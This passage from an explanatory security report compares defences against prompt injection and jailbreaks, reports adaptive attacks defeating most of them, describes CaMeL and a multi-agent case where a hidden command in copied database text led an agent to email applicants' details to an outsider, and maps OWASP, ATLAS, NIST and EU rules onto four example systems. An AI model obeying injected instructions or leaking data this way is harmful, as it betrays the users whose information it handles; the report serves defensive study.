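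*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study broke thirteen image defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. RobustBench's 2020 rankings include four published defences that were at most 1.35% accurate under attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in language models. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they chose the attacks that seemed most promising from four kinds:

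- gradient methods, which use slopes to suggest changes to the tokens
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores
- search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful attempts
- human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence marks outside text, and another repeats the user's request. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist known injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, which also failed when developers used a fixed set of attacks instead of generating new ones throughout training.

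Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. In a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These tests were demanding because the researchers didn't limit themselves to attacks that need few resources, and the automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. Ma and colleagues tried a weaker attacker who learns only whether an injection worked and gets six rounds to improve it. The table gives their results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

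| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Restricts tool use | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
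| CaMeL | Plans before reading outside text | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did slightly worse than the fixed one because it had to be worded differently from existing attacks. PIGuard appeared to stop the fixed attack completely, but it failed against more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. It also removed text that the agent needed. A low attack success rate doesn't always show that a defence works, since the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

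Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified the whole task, but 54.2% of the time when it relied on a document to specify the actions, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference makes sense because a legitimate to-do list also contains instructions, so finding one there doesn't reveal an attack.

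### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The simplest measure is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it. This helps less when the task involves sending mail, because an injection can use the same permission to leak data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

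The software can also ask the user to approve each risky action. This works if the user sees the exact recipient and content and has time to check them, but someone who approves fifty routine requests a day may stop reading the requests.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the restriction into the agent. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail to go to a colleague named Julie, they work together as follows:

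1. A planning model sees the request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, has it summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. A separate model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the owner's rules and allows or blocks the call.

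A hostile email can still make the summary false, but it can't add a step that forwards last month's mail, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. The labels deal with attacks on the data within the plan. If the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Bob's message, an attacker might alter that address, but a rule can use the labels to stop private files from going to an address that came from an email.

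**CaMeL can make a system much less useful.** In the tests by Ma and colleagues, it reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 26.3%. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models in a system where one agent delegates professional tasks to others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o, it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on a typical task.

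Some of the loss arises because the planning model has to write code for a tool's results before seeing them, so it needs an exact description of their format. Stronger models seem to handle this better. But a better model can't remove the whole loss, because a fixed plan rules out tasks in which the next steps depend on what a document says, such as working through a to-do list.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator copied text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated a command hidden in that text as part of the user's request, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

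The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. In a test with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so these rates are weak evidence of how the fix would perform against stronger attackers. The design itself is better evidence, because it keeps outside text away from every planning model. Outside text can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows.

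### Fraud, malware and camera systems

CaMeL's central rule can't be applied directly to a classifier. An email assistant can summarise a message without letting the message determine its actions, but a car's road-sign classifier is useful only if the sign influences what the car does. Owners of such systems can instead limit the effect of any single output or check it against other evidence.

A bank can hold large or unusual payments for human review. This assumes that few payments are suspicious and that a delay does little harm. If a bank handles a million payments a day and reviews 0.1% of them for five minutes each, it needs about 83 hours of reviewers' work a day. A fraudster may also learn which amounts trigger a review and stay below them.

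A company can scan files with several malware detectors and open suspicious ones on an isolated machine. If two detectors each miss 10% of malicious files and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same files, 10% still get through. A detector that works in a different way therefore adds more protection than another copy of the same design. But Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks on language models.

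A car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres every second, which leaves no time to wait for approval. The car can check its camera against a second sensor, but only if that sensor measures the same thing. Lidar can detect an obstacle ahead, but it can't normally read the number on a speed-limit sign. To check that number, the car would need another source, such as a map of known limits.

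## Can one security checklist cover all four?

No list in use in late 2026 covers all four example systems well. Two of the main publishers, OWASP and NIST, write separate guidance for different kinds of AI. MITRE keeps everything in one catalogue and leaves readers to pick out what applies to them.

### The lists in late 2026

OWASP is an international organisation best known for ranking security risks in web applications. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10 deals mainly with predictive models. OWASP still marks this list as a draft, and one copy is numbered 0.3.

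The list for language-model applications is more current. Its latest edition, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out on 3 August. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and a record of real incidents for one-quarter. The security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The vote usually determines the order when the two disagree. For example, a risk that scored 10 in the vote and 2 in the record would rank above one that scored 3 and 9, by 8.0 to 4.5.

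Prompt injection stays in first place on OWASP's list, although the incident record alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP says fewer injections reach the vulnerability databases because developers already work hard to prevent them. That may be right, but these databases mostly list flaws in particular products, so they could also miss injections that work because of how language models in general read text.

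OWASP published another list, for agents, in December 2025. Invicti explains that the language-model list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. An email assistant that can send mail needs both lists. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) took over the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing limits while an agent runs.

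MITRE ATLAS describes attacks instead of ranking risks. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal and links them to case studies and countermeasures. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in autumn 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported that one project had helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and add a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. EC-Council, a training organisation, gives totals of 170 techniques and 57 case studies, far more case studies than the 31 in Bieringer and colleagues' comparison. Any total soon goes out of date because ATLAS has a new release every month.

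NIST's project builds on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for computer systems in general. A control is a safeguard, such as giving each user only the access they need. An overlay selects controls for a particular situation and explains how to apply them there. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. (The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

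So far, only the predictive overlay has an outline, which NIST (2026) issued in January. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. As of 20 October, the project page listed nothing later than the outline. The overlays will be voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

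### What does EU law require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the act classes as high-risk. These systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working lives. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a test.

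These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives the date for high-risk AI built into products as 2 August 2028.

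Even then, Article 15 may not apply directly to any of the four example systems. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the amendment takes machinery out of the act's direct scope and leaves AI requirements for it to separate rules. The original act already treated cars similarly, which excludes the traffic-sign camera. A spam filter, a malware classifier and an ordinary email assistant aren't normally high-risk. But a lender that used one of the credit models tested by Djilani and colleagues to assess borrowers would have to comply, as would a company whose assistant ranked job applicants.

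### The machine learning list

The next table lists ten items from OWASP's machine learning list, using the names given by Astra, a security company. "Applies" means that the attack, in its usual form, makes sense for that system. "Empty" means that the attack has no target there or would gain the attacker almost nothing. The other cells explain what the item means instead for that system.

A transfer learning attack plants behaviour in a pretrained model so that it survives further training. Model skewing uses false feedback to shift what a model learns. An output integrity attack changes the result after the model has produced it.

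| Item | Spam filter | File classifier | Traffic-sign camera | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Applies | Applies | Altering the scene | Inserting instructions |
| Data poisoning | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Model inversion | Learning typical spam words | Empty | Empty | Extracting training text |
| Membership inference | Applies | Empty | Empty | Applies |
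| Model theft | Applies | Applies | Applies | Distillation |
| Supply-chain attack | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Transfer learning attack | Empty | Empty | Applies | Applies |
| Model skewing | Applies | Applies | Empty | Skewing users' ratings |
| Output integrity attack | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Model poisoning | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

These judgements depend on the design. The camera's entry for model skewing is empty only if the manufacturer doesn't retrain the network on pictures from its cars. Its entry for transfer learning would be empty if the manufacturer trained the network from scratch.

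A company could tick "input manipulation" for all four systems, but the tick would mean very little without a description of the test, because each system is tested so differently. For the spam filter, a tester can add ordinary words to known spam and count how many messages reach the inbox. For the file classifier, the tester also has to check that each altered file still runs. For the camera, the tester has to put printed patterns beside a real road and film them over whole approaches and in several kinds of light. For the email assistant, the tester sends messages that contain instructions, then reads both the summary and the log of tool calls.

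The list has no item for the physical scene or the sensor, so the camera's owner could complete it without considering a laser pointed at the lens. ATLAS data reproduced by MISP, a threat-sharing project, does include an entry on physical tools such as patterned stickers, disguises and laser pointers. The machine learning list also omits running costs and, more seriously for the email assistant, the model's permissions.

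### The language-model list

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains several items in the 2026 list. Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs. Hidden context is anything in the model's input that isn't meant for the user, such as the system prompt or tool descriptions. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the software that searches stored text by meaning. Improper output handling happens when other software uses a model's output without checking it.

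| Item | Spam filter | File classifier | Traffic-sign camera | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Empty | Empty | Empty | Applies |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Membership inference | Empty | Empty | Applies |
| Excessive agency | Deleting mail unseen | Deleting files unasked | Braking on one reading | Applies |
| Supply chain | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
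| Data and model poisoning | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Unbounded consumption | Empty | Empty | Reacting too late | Applies |
| Misinformation | Misfiled mail | False alarms | Misread signs | Applies |
| Hidden context exposure | Empty | Empty | Empty | Applies |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Empty | Empty | Empty | Applies |
| Improper output handling | Empty | Empty | Empty | Applies |

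Only the supply chain and poisoning risks carry over unchanged to the three predictive systems. Misinformation carries over only if it means any wrong answer, a definition too broad to guide anyone's work.

"Unbounded consumption" partly carries over to other systems, but its remedy can fail to. The spam filter adds up word counts, so even a long message takes little computation to judge. The file classifier cuts off files at 2 MB, which limits the work in advance. A crowded scene can slow down the camera's detector, but the harm there is that the car has less time to react.

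For the assistant, the loss is mostly money. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition calls for spending caps and automatic cut-offs as well as limits on the number of requests. An assistant that reaches its cap fails to deliver a summary, but a car that stopped reading signs at its cap might be in more danger than one that read them slightly late.

The language-model list also has nothing on the physical scene and no separate item for evasion. The lack of an evasion item matters for language models too, because many depend on classifiers to screen requests.

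Changing the technique can alter a whole column. If the mail provider replaced its logistic regression with a language model, the filter would do the same job, but the entries for prompt injection and hidden context exposure would no longer be empty. The right checklist therefore depends on a product's components as well as its purpose.

### The case for a common core

Some safeguards are useful for any model. All four owners need to control who can change the system, know where its data came from, keep an inventory of its components, log what it does, and plan how to respond to an incident. NIST's outline for predictive AI includes least privilege, event logging and provenance, which would be just as useful for the email assistant. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, covers AI systems under one profile. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* gives an even shorter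 starting point: list the AI in use, analyse the risks, and decide who is responsible for each control.

A shared inventory saves time when, for example, researchers find a flaw in a library that loads model files. The company can look up every product that uses the library in one place, instead of making sure that four teams hear about the flaw and check their separate lists.

Separate lists can also leave gaps where one model's output affects another. Suppose a company relies on its spam filter to screen mail for its email assistant. A message with a hidden instruction for the assistant may not advertise anything, so the filter correctly lets it through. The filter's team has done its job, but the assistant's team was counting on the filter to stop hostile messages.

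The safeguard that diverted suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to a weaker model exposed a less obvious gap. Neither OWASP list has an item for deliberately triggering a classifier, which is the reverse of evading one.

The common core doesn't deal with every attack, though. Access control won't stop a spammer, who needs no special access to send a message. A provenance record can show which website a comment came from but not whether the comment is poisoned. Some general controls are impossible for certain systems. NIST proposes restricting inputs to trusted sources for predictive AI, but a spam filter has to accept messages from strangers in order to judge them.

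NIST assumes that an organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system, and adds a distinct set for each type of AI. This is a sensible compromise, but "predictive AI" is still a very broad type. The outline's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and neither helps a car manufacturer defend against stickers that make a vision system misread a road sign.

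### Can one method replace the lists?

Another possibility is to use one method that produces a different list for each system. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, propose starting with assets, the parts of a system that need protection. They object that frameworks such as ATLAS make defenders analyse the product again for every attack. Their method lets defenders analyse it once and reuse the result:

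1. The defender lists the assets at each stage, from data collection to use. The eight types are inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (design and training settings), the criteria for testing and monitoring, and the results.
2. For each asset, the defender works out which of nine capabilities an attacker could gain. Four are degrees of reading, four are degrees of writing, and the last is blocking access.
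3. For components from outside, the defender records what an attacker might already have done to them, with reasons for trusting or distrusting the supplier.
4. The defender compares these capabilities with a collection of known attacks, each described by the weakest capabilities it requires. If an attacker could have all of them, the attack is relevant.

One capability, "contribute", is the ability to add data without being able to read or change the rest. A stranger who emails the assistant has this capability over the model's input. So does someone who controls a tool's description, even though they can write anything in the description itself. An analyst using the conventional approach, checking only whether an outsider can read or alter an asset, could easily miss both cases.

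Backdoors are a good test of the method because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list the attack's requirements in full. The attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the finished model's inputs. A spammer can do both by filing false reports and writing messages. A malware author can upload files and edit the one the classifier will check. Someone can tamper with a public photograph collection and later put a sticker on a sign. The method correctly marks the attack as relevant to all three systems.

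The method gives the wrong answer for the email assistant. An outsider can contribute an email to the input but can't change the rest of it, and the method ranks "contribute" below "make limited changes". Applied strictly, it would therefore rule out a backdoor. But an attacker could trigger Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor just by contributing text, and their file-path trigger needed no access to the input.

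The requirements come from an example about an image classifier that screens advertisements, where they are reasonable. A defender could correct the result by adding a separate entry for language models. But the method would then depend on someone keeping an accurate list of attacks for each kind of model, which is the task it was supposed to make easier. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues present existing frameworks as a natural complement to their approach.

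Kiribuchi and colleagues start with the attacks and link them to their impacts. Their eleven types are:

- model extraction
- gathering information about training data
- model poisoning
- data poisoning
- evasion
- energy-latency attacks, which raise running costs or delays
- prompt stealing
- prompt injection
- code injection
- adversarial fine-tuning, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards
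- Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory

The mapping links attacks to impacts such as information leaks, system compromise and resource exhaustion, and groups these impacts into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A company that mainly fears a leak can use it to find the attacks that could cause one. The mapping is also broader than some other frameworks. For example, it includes code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, which have no counterpart in the NIST taxonomy.

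However, the three classes of loss are too broad for a company to use in setting priorities. Spam in the inbox and a car that drives through a stop sign are both failures of integrity. The same prompt injection can spoil a summary or leak a year's email, depending on the assistant's tools. A single method can help each team find its risks, but the team still needs to know which attacks apply to its kind of model and what the model's output can affect.

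### What should each owner do first?

The four comparison questions are who supplies the inputs, what limits changes to them, what the output can cause, and who supplies the training data. The order of security work depends on the answers, so it differs for each system.

| System | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Check users' reports and test each retrained filter | Retrain on new spam | Let users recover blocked mail |
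| File classifier | Add another check before a suspicious file can run | Delay the labelling of new files | Limit feedback to people testing files |
| Traffic-sign camera | Compare the reading with other evidence | Test whole approaches in varied conditions | Verify training pictures and downloaded networks |
| Email assistant | Remove unnecessary permissions and check commands | Keep secrets out of the input | Test with adaptive injections |

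The owners of the first two systems have different priorities because a missed malicious file usually does more harm than a missed spam message. The file classifier's owner should first make sure that there are other defenses besides the classifier's verdict, while the spam filter's owner should worry more about poisoned training data, which can spoil the filter for every user.

For the car's camera, the checklist should start with comparing each sign reading with a map or another source, because nobody has time to check it by hand. The car also needs a safe way to behave when the sources disagree. Privacy attacks can go near the bottom of the list if the training pictures show only public signs.

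The order for the email assistant differs from OWASP's ranking, which puts prompt injection first and excessive agency third. The company that builds the assistant usually can't retrain the model, but it can remove permissions. If the assistant can then only read and summarise, with no way to send data out, misinformation moves close to the top, though OWASP ranks it seventh.
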